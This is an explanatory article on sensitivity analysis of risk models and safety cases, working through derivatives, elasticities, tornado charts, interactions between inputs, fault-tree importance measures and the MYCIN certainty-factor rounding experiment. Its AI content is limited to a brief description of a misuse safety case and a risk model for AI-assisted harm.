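# Sensitivity analysis of safety cases and risk models to uncertain numbers

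## What it means for a conclusion to depend on a number

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the result of a calculation changes when the numbers that go into it change. It matters most when nobody knows those numbers exactly but somebody still has to act on the result, such as a regulator licensing a reactor or a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, give three reasons for doing it. Analysts want to know how far they can rely on a conclusion, how best to control the system they are studying, and which numbers most deserve further measurement. In this field, an input (many authors say "parameter") is any number that the calculation needs and whose true value is uncertain. Its nominal value is the best estimate, which the analyst uses before varying anything.

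### Safety cases, risk models and expert systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition closely follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard; the official text is in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online guidance. The evidence might be test reports, or a fault tree, which is a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The idea spread after a British committee of the 1970s found that detailed safety rules encouraged compliance without thought and were often out of date by the time they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques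 for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, 2016). Operators then had to assess their own risks and justify their own precautions. AI developers have also taken up the method since 2024. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI versions mostly defend the release of a finished model, while an aerospace engineer would also have to defend the earlier design decisions.

One such AI example comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards in place, the assistant adds less than some threshold T to the expected harm, so it calculates the risk with and without the assistant and compares the difference with T. Risk is the expected number of attempts a year, times the expected damage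 per success, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, so it is averaged over the lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the risk by wasting some of that time. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they urge caution wherever a safety case is highly sensitive to its details.

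A formula of this sort is a risk model, a calculation that combines frequencies, probabilities and sizes of harm into an estimate of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three terms: how often something sets off a dangerous sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, and it gives every step of the attack its own probability. A regulator can then compare the result with a limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The output of a risk model can also serve as evidence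 in a safety case.

Expert systems, which come from a different tradition, are programs that reach conclusions from rules or probabilities that specialists supply. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing and treating bacterial infections, used if-then rules. Other systems use probabilities throughout. One of these, a Dutch system built with two specialists from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, uses up to 25 symptoms and test results to estimate how far a patient's cancer of the oesophagus has advanced. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, report that the stage the system rated most probable matched the medical record for 133 of 156 patients.

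### Where the numbers come from

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example draws on several sources. Specialists in the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage, and the time attackers will invest. Tests of the model without safeguards help the specialists judge how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success. A red team, whose job is to break the safeguards, shows how long it takes to evade them.

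Published figures and records often measure something slightly different from what the model needs, even though they look more solid than opinion. Van der Gaag and Renooij point out that medical papers commonly report how many patients with a disease show a symptom but not how many people without the disease show it, although a diagnosis needs both. Hospital records omit the intermediate stages of a disease that nobody can observe. The shortage is worse for AI risk, where Murray and colleagues found so little data on harm directly traceable to AI systems that they asked experts for most of their inputs, each as a most likely value with an interval around it.

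Many inputs are somebody's judgement, and people misjudge probabilities in known ways. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) reviews the evidence. People start from a first figure and adjust it too little. They also neglect background frequencies. Psychologists gave people a description of a man that revealed nothing about his job, and said he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Their median estimate of the chance that he was an engineer was 50%, but the correct answer was 30%. Overconfidence is worst for probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which is a problem for safety work because many of its important numbers are in those ranges.

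Careful questioning helps experts put a probability on an event. In a reference lottery, the interviewer offers an expert two bets. One pays $10,000 if a certain patient turns out to have raised calcium in the blood, and $1 otherwise. The other pays $10,000 with a stated probability p, and $1 otherwise. The interviewer adjusts p until the expert no longer prefers either bet, and that p is the expert's probability. The method is slow, and a large network may need thousands of numbers. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore recommend starting with quick guesses, each with a pessimistically wide interval, and then using sensitivity analysis to find the few that are worth more work. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Survey of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, suggest much the same for large engineering studies, where consulting experts can be a major part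 of the cost.

### Probability, odds and Bayesian networks

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, gives a scale for sensibly comparing errors in very small and very large probabilities. For example, a change from 0.001 to 0.01 and a change from 0.5 to 0.509 are equal as differences in probability, but the first makes a rare event ten times as common and the second hardly matters. In base-10 log-odds, the first is a step of 1.00 and the second a step of 0.016. The scale is symmetrical around a probability of 0.5, so a move from 0.99 to 0.999 is also a step of about 1.

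Bayes' theorem tells how evidence should change a probability. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, with the upright bar read as "given",

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

The same rule is simpler in odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if h is true divided by its probability if h is false. In log-odds, this multiplication becomes addition.

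Van der Gaag and Renooij use a small invented example about brain tumours, and its numbers are convenient here. Before any examination, 8% of the patients in question have a tumour, which is odds of 0.087. Severe headaches occur in 80% of patients with a tumour and 60% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. For a patient with headaches the odds rise to 0.116, a probability of 10.4%. A CT scan is far more informative: it comes out positive for 95% of patients with a tumour and 10% of the others, a ratio of 9.5. If this patient's scan is positive, the odds become 1.10 and the probability 52%. (Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that, once one knows whether there is a tumour, the headaches carry no further information about the scan.)

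A Bayesian network combines many such relations. It is a graph of uncertain variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. In the tumour example, an arrow runs from metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) to brain tumour, and others run from brain tumour to headaches and to the scan result. Multiplying the right entries from the tables gives the probability of any complete combination of values, and adding the probabilities of all the combinations in which an event occurs gives the probability of that event. The 8% probability of a brain tumour is such a sum. Metastatic cancer is present in 20% of patients, and 20% of these have a tumour, compared with 5% of the rest, so the total is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08.

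The example has six yes-or-no variables and needs 13 probabilities, whereas a table of all the combinations would need 63. It needs fewer because some arrows are missing, and each missing arrow is an assumption about independence. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the model has a structural error, which is a mistake in its form rather than in a number.

### Output, ranking and decision

Suppose one of those 13 probabilities is wrong. Correcting it may change the output (here, the probability of a tumour), the ranking (which diagnosis is most probable), or the decision (what the doctor does). These do not always change together, and much confusion about whether a model is "sensitive" comes from failing to distinguish them.

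The oesophageal cancer network ranks the possible stages of a patient's cancer by probability, and the leading stage is much further ahead for some patients than for others. For one patient, the network gave stage IVA a probability of 0.82 and the next most likely stage 0.09. For another, it gave stage IIA 0.3753 and stage III 0.3714. The stage in the medical record was III, so this patient counted among the network's 23 errors, although a shift of less than half a percentage point between the two stages would have made the answer correct. A third patient counted as a success even though three stages had probabilities between 0.29 and 0.36. Van der Gaag and Renooij rightly take such cases as a reason to distrust the bare percentage of correct answers.

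Decisions depend on thresholds as well as probabilities. In the tumour example, van der Gaag and Renooij suppose that a doctor sends the patient home if the probability of a tumour is below 4.5%, treats at once if it is above 56%, and orders a scan in between. The patient with headaches, at 10.4%, gets a scan. She would also get one at 6% or at 40%, so the output could vary more than sixfold without changing the decision. Raising the probability from 45% to 55% changes the ranking, making a tumour the more likely diagnosis, but the doctor still orders the scan. Lowering it from 5% to 4% leaves the ranking unchanged but cancels the scan. A finding that rough numbers are good enough therefore applies only to what the experimenters measured, and a reader needs to know whether that was the output, the ranking or the decision.

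### Two kinds of analysis, two kinds of uncertainty

Helton and colleagues make the standard distinction between uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain the result is, given the uncertainty in the inputs. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to that uncertainty. For example, an uncertainty analysis of a chemical plant might show that the expected number of accidents lies between one and thirty per century, and a sensitivity analysis might show that most of this spread comes from uncertainty about a single valve. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Sensitivity Analysis*, advises running the two together, and in practice the same computer runs often serve for both.

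Analysts use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Ferson and Tucker complain that "sensitivity analysis" has come to mean different things to different analysts. Many reserve it for dividing up the variation of the output among the inputs, which doesn't work for older calculations where every input is a fixed number and nothing varies. Others use it for trying a range of assumptions and reporting the range of conclusions, which their colleagues would call uncertainty analysis. A definition broad enough for most of this work is that sensitivity analysis finds out how strongly the output, or the decision based on it, depends on each input.

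Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a quantity that has one fixed value for the purposes of the analysis. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the system itself. If nobody has measured the failure rate of a make of pump well, the uncertainty about that rate is epistemic. Whether a particular pump fails next Tuesday is aleatory, and would remain so even if the rate were known exactly. Further testing reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which is why some authors call the two kinds reducible and irreducible. A single input can involve both. For example, wave heights at a sea wall vary from storm to storm, and engineers may also be unsure how widely they vary.

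### A running example

A small invented risk model is enough to try out most of the methods. Attackers try to misuse an organisation's system about 50 times a year. Each attempt has to pass two steps. It passes the first with probability 0.2 and, if it does, passes the second with probability 0.1. A safeguard then stops 95% of the attempts that pass both steps. Each attempt that the safeguard misses is a harmful event. All harmful events count as equally bad, so the calculation can leave out the size of the harm.

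| Input | Symbol | Nominal value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | n | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Probability of passing the first step | p₁ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Probability of passing the second step | p₂ | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Share of remaining attempts that the safeguard stops | s | 95% | 90% to 99% |

The risk R, in harmful events a year, is

R = n × p₁ × p₂ × (1 − s) = 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

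At the nominal values, the safeguard reduces successful attempts from an average of one a year to one in twenty years. The organisation will keep the system running only while the estimated risk is below its limit of 0.1 events a year, or one in ten years. The nominal estimate is half that limit.

R is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to any single year. Most years would pass without a harmful event even if the true risk were at the limit, and one could still occur in a given year if the risk were far below it. That variation is aleatory, whereas the ranges in the table express epistemic uncertainty. The organisation believes that each input has one true value within its range but does not know what it is. So far the ranges have no probabilities attached, so they do not imply that 60 attempts a year is more likely than 100, or that a high value of one input makes a high value of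 another more likely.

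## Changing one input at a time

The simplest test of a risk model is to change one input, leave the others at their nominal values and recalculate the result. This one-at-a-time analysis takes only a few calculations and needs no probability distributions. It is also easy to interpret, because any change in the result must come from the input that was changed. Its forms include derivatives, elasticities, tornado charts, switching values and the importance measures used for fault trees.

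### Derivatives and elasticities

The derivative of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in that input. In the running example, R = n × p₁ × p₂ × (1 − s), so the derivative with respect to the number of attempts is p₁ × p₂ × (1 − s) = 0.001. Each extra attempt a year therefore adds 0.001 harmful events a year. The derivatives for the two steps are 0.25 and 0.5, and the one for the safeguard is −1. If the model is a long computer program, the analyst can estimate a derivative by running the program with the input at x and at x + Δ, then dividing the change in the output by Δ.

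These four numbers are hard to compare because they depend on units. One attempt is a small step for n, whereas a step of 1 covers the whole scale of a probability. The usual remedy is the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input:

elasticity = (derivative of R with respect to x) × x / R.

For the number of attempts, this is 0.001 × 50 / 0.05 = 1, and it is also 1 for each of the two steps. For the safeguard it is −1 × 0.95 / 0.05 = −19. The safeguard's figure is large because the risk is proportional to the share of attempts it misses, which is small. A fall from 95% to 90% is a relative change of only about 5%, but it doubles the misses from 5% to 10%. This doubles the risk from 0.05 to 0.1 events a year, the organisation's limit.

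The elasticity of −19 depends on how the organisation recorded the input. If it had recorded the share of attempts that the safeguard misses (5%) instead of the share it stops (95%), the elasticity would have been 1, like the others. The elasticity also depends on the nominal value. It equals −s/(1 − s), where s is the share stopped, so it is −9 when s is 90% and −99 when s is 99%. A small error in the measured effectiveness of a very good safeguard therefore causes a large percentage error in the estimated risk.

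An input with a large elasticity may not be a problem if its value is known precisely. If the organisation knew the 95% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the error in the risk would be only 2%. An input with an elasticity of 1 could matter far more if it might be wrong by a factor of ten.

Elasticities describe small changes, and they can be badly wrong for large ones when the graph of output against input is curved. Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa (2025), in *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*, model a protein whose molecules multiply at a rate of 0.1 per second and break down at a rate of 1 per second, and test the model by raising each rate by 20%. The average number of molecules after t seconds is the starting number times e^((0.1 − 1)t). After one second, the elasticity for the breakdown rate is −1, so a 20% increase in that rate should remove 20% of the molecules, but it actually removes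 18%. After five seconds, the elasticity is −5, so the same increase should remove every molecule, but it actually removes 63%.

### Tornado charts and switching values

A tornado chart has one horizontal bar for each input, extending from the lowest to the highest output produced by varying that input alone. The bars are ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) describes charts that show the effect of moving every input by a fixed amount in either direction, and reports that they are common in medicine. The alternative is to move each input across its own plausible range.

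The choice of how far to move each input can decide which one looks most important. If the organisation moves each input by 5% of its nominal value, the risk ranges from 0.0475 to 0.0525 for the attempts and for each step, but from 0.0025 to 0.0975 for the safeguard, whose bar is 19 times as long. (A 10% increase would be impossible for the safeguard, because it would then have to stop 104.5% of attempts.) If the organisation instead moves each input over the range it considers plausible, the bars are nearly equal.

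| Input | Elasticity | Risk over the stated range | Length of bar | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | −19 | 0.010 to 0.100 | 0.090 | 90% |
| Attempts per year | 1 | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.080 | 100 |
| First step | 1 | 0.025 to 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.4 |
| Second step | 1 | 0.025 to 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.2 |

Bars based on plausible ranges are a better guide to what to measure next, because they reflect both how uncertain each input is and how steeply the risk responds to it. But if an overconfident expert gives an input too narrow a range, its bar will be too short.

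The last column of the table gives the switching value, which is the value of an input at which the conclusion changes if the other inputs stay at their nominal values. To find it, the analyst sets the risk equal to the limit and solves for the input. For the safeguard, 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 gives s = 0.90. A switching value doesn't require anyone to agree on a range. The organisation can report that the risk stays below the limit if there are fewer than 100 attempts a year, and readers can judge how likely that is.

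Some decisions have a switching value on each side of the estimate. In the brain tumour example, the doctor orders a scan if the probability of a tumour is between 4.5% and 56%. Severe headaches multiply the odds by 1.33, so a patient who has them gets a scan if the share of such patients with a tumour is between 3.4% and 49% before any examination. The estimate of 8% could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the patient would still get the scan.

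The running example has much less margin, since each input reaches its switching value exactly at the bad end of its range. Even so, a hurried reader could find the chart reassuring, because no single input takes the risk above 0.1 anywhere in its range.

### Several inputs wrong at once

If all four inputs are at their worst values, the risk is 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.8 events a year, eight times the limit. Moving any one input to its worst value doubles the risk, so moving all four multiplies it by 16.

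Much smaller errors in the four estimates are enough, even if the estimates are unlikely to all be as wrong as they can be in the same direction. With 60 attempts a year, step probabilities of 0.24 and 0.12, and a safeguard that stops 94% of attempts, every input is close to its nominal value, but the risk is 0.104. Each of these changes alone would raise the risk by only 20%.

One-at-a-time analysis misses this because it measures each input's effect with the others fixed at their nominal values, and the effect can change when the others take different values. The derivative of the risk with respect to the safeguard's effectiveness is −1 at the nominal values, but −8 when the other three inputs are at their worst. When the effect of one input depends on the value of another, statisticians say that the two interact. Some of the papers that Saltelli and colleagues read reported the lowest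 and highest outputs from one-at-a-time runs as the full uncertainty in the result, which leaves out interactions. For the running example, this would give a range of 0.01 to 0.10, when the full range is 0.001 to 0.8.

An analyst who always starts from the best estimates and changes one input at a time may never come across a dangerous combination of inputs. It is easy to see that inputs multiply in a short formula, but in a large simulation the dangerous combination may be invisible. *Most Published Sensitivity Analyses Are Wrong* (Saltelli, UABDivulga, 2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs.

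Saltelli and Annoni (2010) made this complaint geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. They rescale every input so that its range has length 1 and its nominal value is in the middle. The possible combinations of two inputs then fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of more fill a hypercube. Moving one input from the centre to the end of its range covers a distance of ½. Every point in a one-at-a-time analysis therefore lies within a sphere of radius ½ that touches the faces of the cube but doesn't reach its corners.

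With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube. With four, as in the running example, it fills 31%, and with ten only 0.25%. The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, also get further away. With four inputs they are twice as far from the centre as any point the analyst tries, and with ten more than three times as far. These percentages overstate how much of the cube the analyst explores, because the analyst tries only points on the lines that cross at the sphere's centre.

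The argument concerns which parts of the input space the analyst has tested, and it doesn't prove that the model behaves surprisingly elsewhere. A model with ten inputs could behave just as simply in the corners as at the centre. But the analyst would need another reason to believe so, such as knowledge of the model's form, because the one-at-a-time runs provide no evidence about the corners.

### How common the practice is

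In their 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues measured how often researchers rely on the method. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found about 6,000 journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that other researchers copy highly cited work. They read 324 papers and dropped 44, mostly because they had no relevant analysis or varied only one input, which left 280.

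Of these papers, 34% changed one input at a time and 41% used global methods, which move the inputs together over their whole ranges. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. The models were clearly nonlinear in 61% of the papers and clearly linear in only 7%. More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology.

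The review's headline figures are less clear than these counts. Saltelli and colleagues put the share of papers that fail to explore the inputs properly at 42% in their abstract and at "up to 65%" in their conclusion. They say the share is still over 20% if every model of uncertain form is counted as linear. Saltelli's 2016 article put the figure at 96% of analyses in 2014, but that came from a computer search for the names of global techniques, and Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge in the later review that such searches miss simpler global methods. The 34% is the safest number to quote. It counts weak methods rather than wrong conclusions, because the reviewers classified the analyses without repeating them.

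They offer several explanations for why modellers change one input at a time. Many modellers have little training in statistics and copy the methods of well-known papers in their own field. Changing many inputs together also makes a program more likely to crash, although this is a good way to find its bugs. A less innocent explanation is that an honest analysis may give an inconveniently wide range of results, such as a cost-benefit study's range from large losses to large gains. In medicine and economics, some researchers varied all the inputs together to find the overall uncertainty, then changed them one at a time to rank them. Plotting the outputs they already had against each input would have given them a better ranking.

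### When one at a time is enough

Saltelli and colleagues accept changing one input at a time for linear models, where each derivative is the same everywhere. The method also works for any model that is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, even if some terms are curved, because the effect of changing one input then doesn't depend on the values of the others.

A product can be treated in the same way, since its logarithm is a sum. An organisation that knows its risk model is a pure product can multiply the one-at-a-time results. Four doublings of 0.05 give 0.8, which is the correct worst case. The runs in the running example were therefore sound, but it would be a mistake to read the longest bar as the worst case. The shortcut fails if the model has a second route to harm that adds to the first, because the total is then no longer a product.

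Changing one input at a time is also safe when the errors are small. If the number of attempts, the two step probabilities and the share of attempts that the safeguard misses are all 2% too low, adding the four separate effects gives an error of 8% in the risk, compared with an exact figure of 8.2%. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) note in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that local methods, such as derivatives, describe the model only around one chosen point. That is enough if the analyst is confident that the true values are close to that point.

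One-at-a-time analysis is also enough to show that a conclusion is fragile when one plausible change to one input takes the risk over the limit. If no single change does, the organisation cannot infer that the conclusion is safe, because two or three changes together might still take the risk over it.

### Importance measures for fault trees

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have their own one-at-a-time measures for fault trees. A fault tree works back from an accident, the "top event", to basic events such as a pump failure or an operator's mistake. The measures rank the basic events by how much the probability of the top event depends on them. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) likens several of these measures to partial derivatives, because they hold the probabilities of all the other events constant.

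Let Q be the probability of the top event and qᵢ the probability of basic event i. Let Q(1ᵢ) be the probability of the top event if event i is certain to happen, and Q(0ᵢ) its probability if event i cannot happen. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give these formulas:

- Birnbaum importance = Q(1ᵢ) − Q(0ᵢ)
- Risk achievement worth = Q(1ᵢ) / Q
- Risk reduction worth = Q / Q(0ᵢ)
- Fussell-Vesely importance ≈ (sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain i) / Q

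A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is sufficient to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The Birnbaum importance is also the derivative of Q with respect to qᵢ. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the Fussell-Vesely measure slightly differently in its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), as the fraction by which the risk falls if the event cannot happen. Defined this way, it is exactly the elasticity of Q with respect to qᵢ. The two definitions usually give similar values when failures are rare.

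Suppose a cooling system has one valve, which all the water must pass through, and two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone. The valve fails with probability 0.0001 and each pump with probability 0.01, independently. The system fails if the valve fails or if both pumps fail, so its minimal cut sets are the valve alone and the pair of pumps. Each cut set has a probability of 0.0001, so Q is about 0.0002.

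| Measure | Valve | Each pump | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | 1 | 0.01 | How much does the system's failure probability change for a given change in the component's? |
| Fussell-Vesely | 0.5 | 0.5 | What fraction of the present risk involves this component? |
| Risk reduction worth | 2 | 2 | By what factor would the risk fall if the component never failed? |
| Risk achievement worth | 5,000 | 50 | By what factor would the risk rise if the component were certain to fail? |

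Half of the present risk comes from the valve and half from the pumps. Making either the valve or one pump perfect would halve the risk, so an engineer looking for improvements could start with either component. But an engineer deciding what to protect from neglect should start with the valve, because the system fails if the valve fails, whereas if one pump fails the other still works 99% of the time.

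In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined the two "worth" measures, recommending risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding where maintenance and reliability checks matter most. Fussell-Vesely values can add up to more than 1, so reading them as shares of a total can be misleading. The valve and the two pumps each have a value of 0.5, which adds up to 1.5, because the pumps appear in the same cut set and its full contribution counts toward each pump's value.

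Birnbaum importance depends only on the rest of the system, not on how likely the component itself is to fail. Haugen and Rausand note that this may count as a weakness, but it makes the measure useful when the failure probabilities are still guesses. Like van der Gaag and Renooij, they would refine only the guesses that score highly. To account for data quality, the NRC glossary also defines uncertainty importance, which multiplies the Birnbaum importance by the standard deviation of the input (how widely its possible values spread). If the standard deviation is 0.0001 for the valve and 0.01 for a pump, the two contribute equally to the uncertainty about Q.

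Rough numbers are often good enough to rank basic events by importance. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the probability of the top event. The importances also tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so the ranking hardly depended on precise data. They add that because data on human error are scarce, analysts commonly start with deliberately high error rates, then study more carefully only those that noticeably change the result.

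Like any one-at-a-time method, these measures can miss the combined effect of several changes. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), warned that a group of components can be important even when none of its members is. The committee was considering plans to use the measures to decide which equipment in nuclear plants needed special treatment, a decision that can affect many similar components at once. In the cooling system, suppose less maintenance raises a pump's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.03. If this happens to one pump, Q doubles to 0.0004. If it happens to both, Q rises to 0.001, five times its original value, although adding the two separate effects would predict only 0.0006.

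The committee also objected to the cut-offs. Under one scheme, a component was highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.1, if its risk achievement worth was above 100, or if the two were above 0.005 and 2 respectively. Other schemes used other numbers, and nobody knew how any of these cut-offs related to the frequency of reactor core damage. The committee advised that the experts who classify the equipment should also see sensitivity analyses, the results of alternative methods, and estimates of what these results imply for the risk.

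## Early medical programs: rounding the numbers and replacing them with estimates

In 1979 two researchers on a Stanford project rounded the numbers in a medical program called MYCIN more and more coarsely to see when it would start to recommend different drugs. The numbers were mostly doctors' judgements of how strongly one finding suggested another. Most of the recommendations stayed the same even with the coarsest rounding. In 1972 a group in Leeds had replaced the probabilities in a program for diagnosing abdominal pain, which came from patients' records, with clinicians' estimates, and the program became significantly less accurate. Both experiments changed many numbers together, so they could reveal combined effects that changing one number at a time misses.

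### How MYCIN chose antibiotics

MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics, at first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis as well. It began with 200 if-then rules and had almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives several examples. One rule applies to organisms that have not been identified for certain. If such an organism is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and is Gram-negative (it does not hold the purple dye in a standard laboratory test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly a rule's evidence supports its conclusion, from −1 (the evidence disproves it) to +1 (the evidence proves it).

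Bayes' theorem was the obvious alternative. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, says its main practical difficulty is that doctors seldom have enough data to estimate the probabilities it needs. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, some of the program's designers also preferred to ask specialists for one number per rule, although they knew of sounder methods that needed two or more.

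To apply a rule, MYCIN took its degree of belief in the least certain condition and multiplied it by the rule's factor. If it was sure of everything in the example except that the organism grew in oxygen, which it believed to degree 0.7, the rule would support its conclusion with a strength of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, MYCIN combined them as

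X + Y(1 − X).

If two rules of strengths X and Y support the same conclusion, the second closes a fraction Y of the gap between X and certainty. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.5 combine to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, in either order. The total never exceeds 1 but approaches it quickly. Five rules of strength 0.3 combine to about 0.83.

When MYCIN checked whether a rule's conditions held, it ignored any belief of 0.2 or less. The designers added this cutoff to keep the program from pursuing very weak leads and asking the doctor extra questions that could hardly affect the result.

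By the end of a consultation, MYCIN had a list of possible organisms, each with a total. It cut the list at the largest gap between neighbouring totals and looked for drugs that would cover every organism above the cut. With totals of 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.20, it would keep the first three organisms. Other rules listed suitable drugs for each organism. The rule for *Bacteroides* rated clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99, erythromycin at 0.57 and tetracycline at 0.28. If one drug works against all three organisms, the doctor can treat the patient without knowing which is responsible.

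### Rounding the certainty factors

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports the experiment, which Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, ran with Greg Cooper. By then MYCIN had about 500 rules, and all but about 60 had certainty factors. Clancey and Cooper took ten meningitis cases from an earlier evaluation and ran them with the factors rounded to five different scales. On the scale with five intervals, for example, a positive factor could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and they rounded negative factors the same way. They rounded only the factors in the rules, so the totals could still take any value.

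| Number of intervals | Largest possible change to a factor | Cases with the same organisms and therapy | Cases with different organisms | Cases with different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are a subset of those in the column before it, because the therapy changed only when the list of organisms did. With two intervals, the list changed in nine cases out of ten, but seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. Whether MYCIN appears sensitive or robust to rounding therefore depends on whether one compares the intermediate lists or the final choice of drugs.

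The project members had expected some of this stability from the way the rules fitted together. MYCIN's chains of inference were short, and the conditions at the start of a rule were often certain, so errors had little chance to multiply. If four rules in a chain all have factors that are 10% too high, the final strength is 46% too high, compared with 10% for a single rule. Most conclusions also rested on one rule, so the program used the combining function for only a few important questions. The therapy, however, was probably stable because a single drug covers many organisms, which would not help a program that had to name one disease.

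The combining function also reduces the effect of some errors. The derivative of X + Y(1 − X) with respect to Y is 1 − X, so the more support a conclusion already has, the less the next rule's factor matters. If the other rules have brought the total to 0.8, an error of 0.2 in the next factor changes the total by only 0.04.

Ten cases are too few to show that a change of therapy is rare. Even if rounding to five intervals changed the therapy for one patient in four, a sample of ten would show no changes about 6% of the time. The small sample may also explain why four intervals left more cases unchanged than five did. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concludes that MYCIN's factors can be changed by 0.2 in either direction. That margin is generous, since rounding to three intervals moves no factor by more than 0.17 yet changed half of the lists. The claim is more plausible for therapy,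 where the same rounding changed one case in ten.

Clancey and Cooper also compared the drugs MYCIN chose with rounded factors only against those it chose with the original factors. They could test whether rounding changed the choice of drugs, but not whether either choice was right. If the specialists had overrated some kind of evidence throughout, the rounded factors would have kept most of that mistake.

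### Small factors near the cutoff

Three years before the experiment, members of the project had argued by email about whether the exact values mattered. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, wanted to add up many small pieces of clinical evidence until they justified treating for an organism, whatever the laboratory results suggested. He therefore gave his rules factors such as 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which were weaker than those in most of the older rules.

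Clancey objected. He had found that, in the existing system, changes of up to 0.2 made no difference to which rules MYCIN used, as long as the factors stayed above the cutoff. He expected small differences to matter much more below the cutoff, and they can. Two rules with factors of 0.10 combine to 0.19, which MYCIN ignores. Raising one of them by 0.05, to 0.15, brings the total to 0.235, and MYCIN acts on it. By contrast, the factor of a lone rule could fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and still be well above the cutoff.

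Yu questioned the claim that the system was insensitive to its factors: "Certainly, this is not true for the meningitis rules." Clancey replied that he had meant only whether rules succeeded and led to other rules, not calculations that compared factors as percentages. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, doubted that medical science was exact enough to support such fine distinctions. She added that specialists on the East Coast would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers. Yu thought such disagreement was a reason to be precise. He wrote that the project should know if another doctor had data that contradicted a factor.

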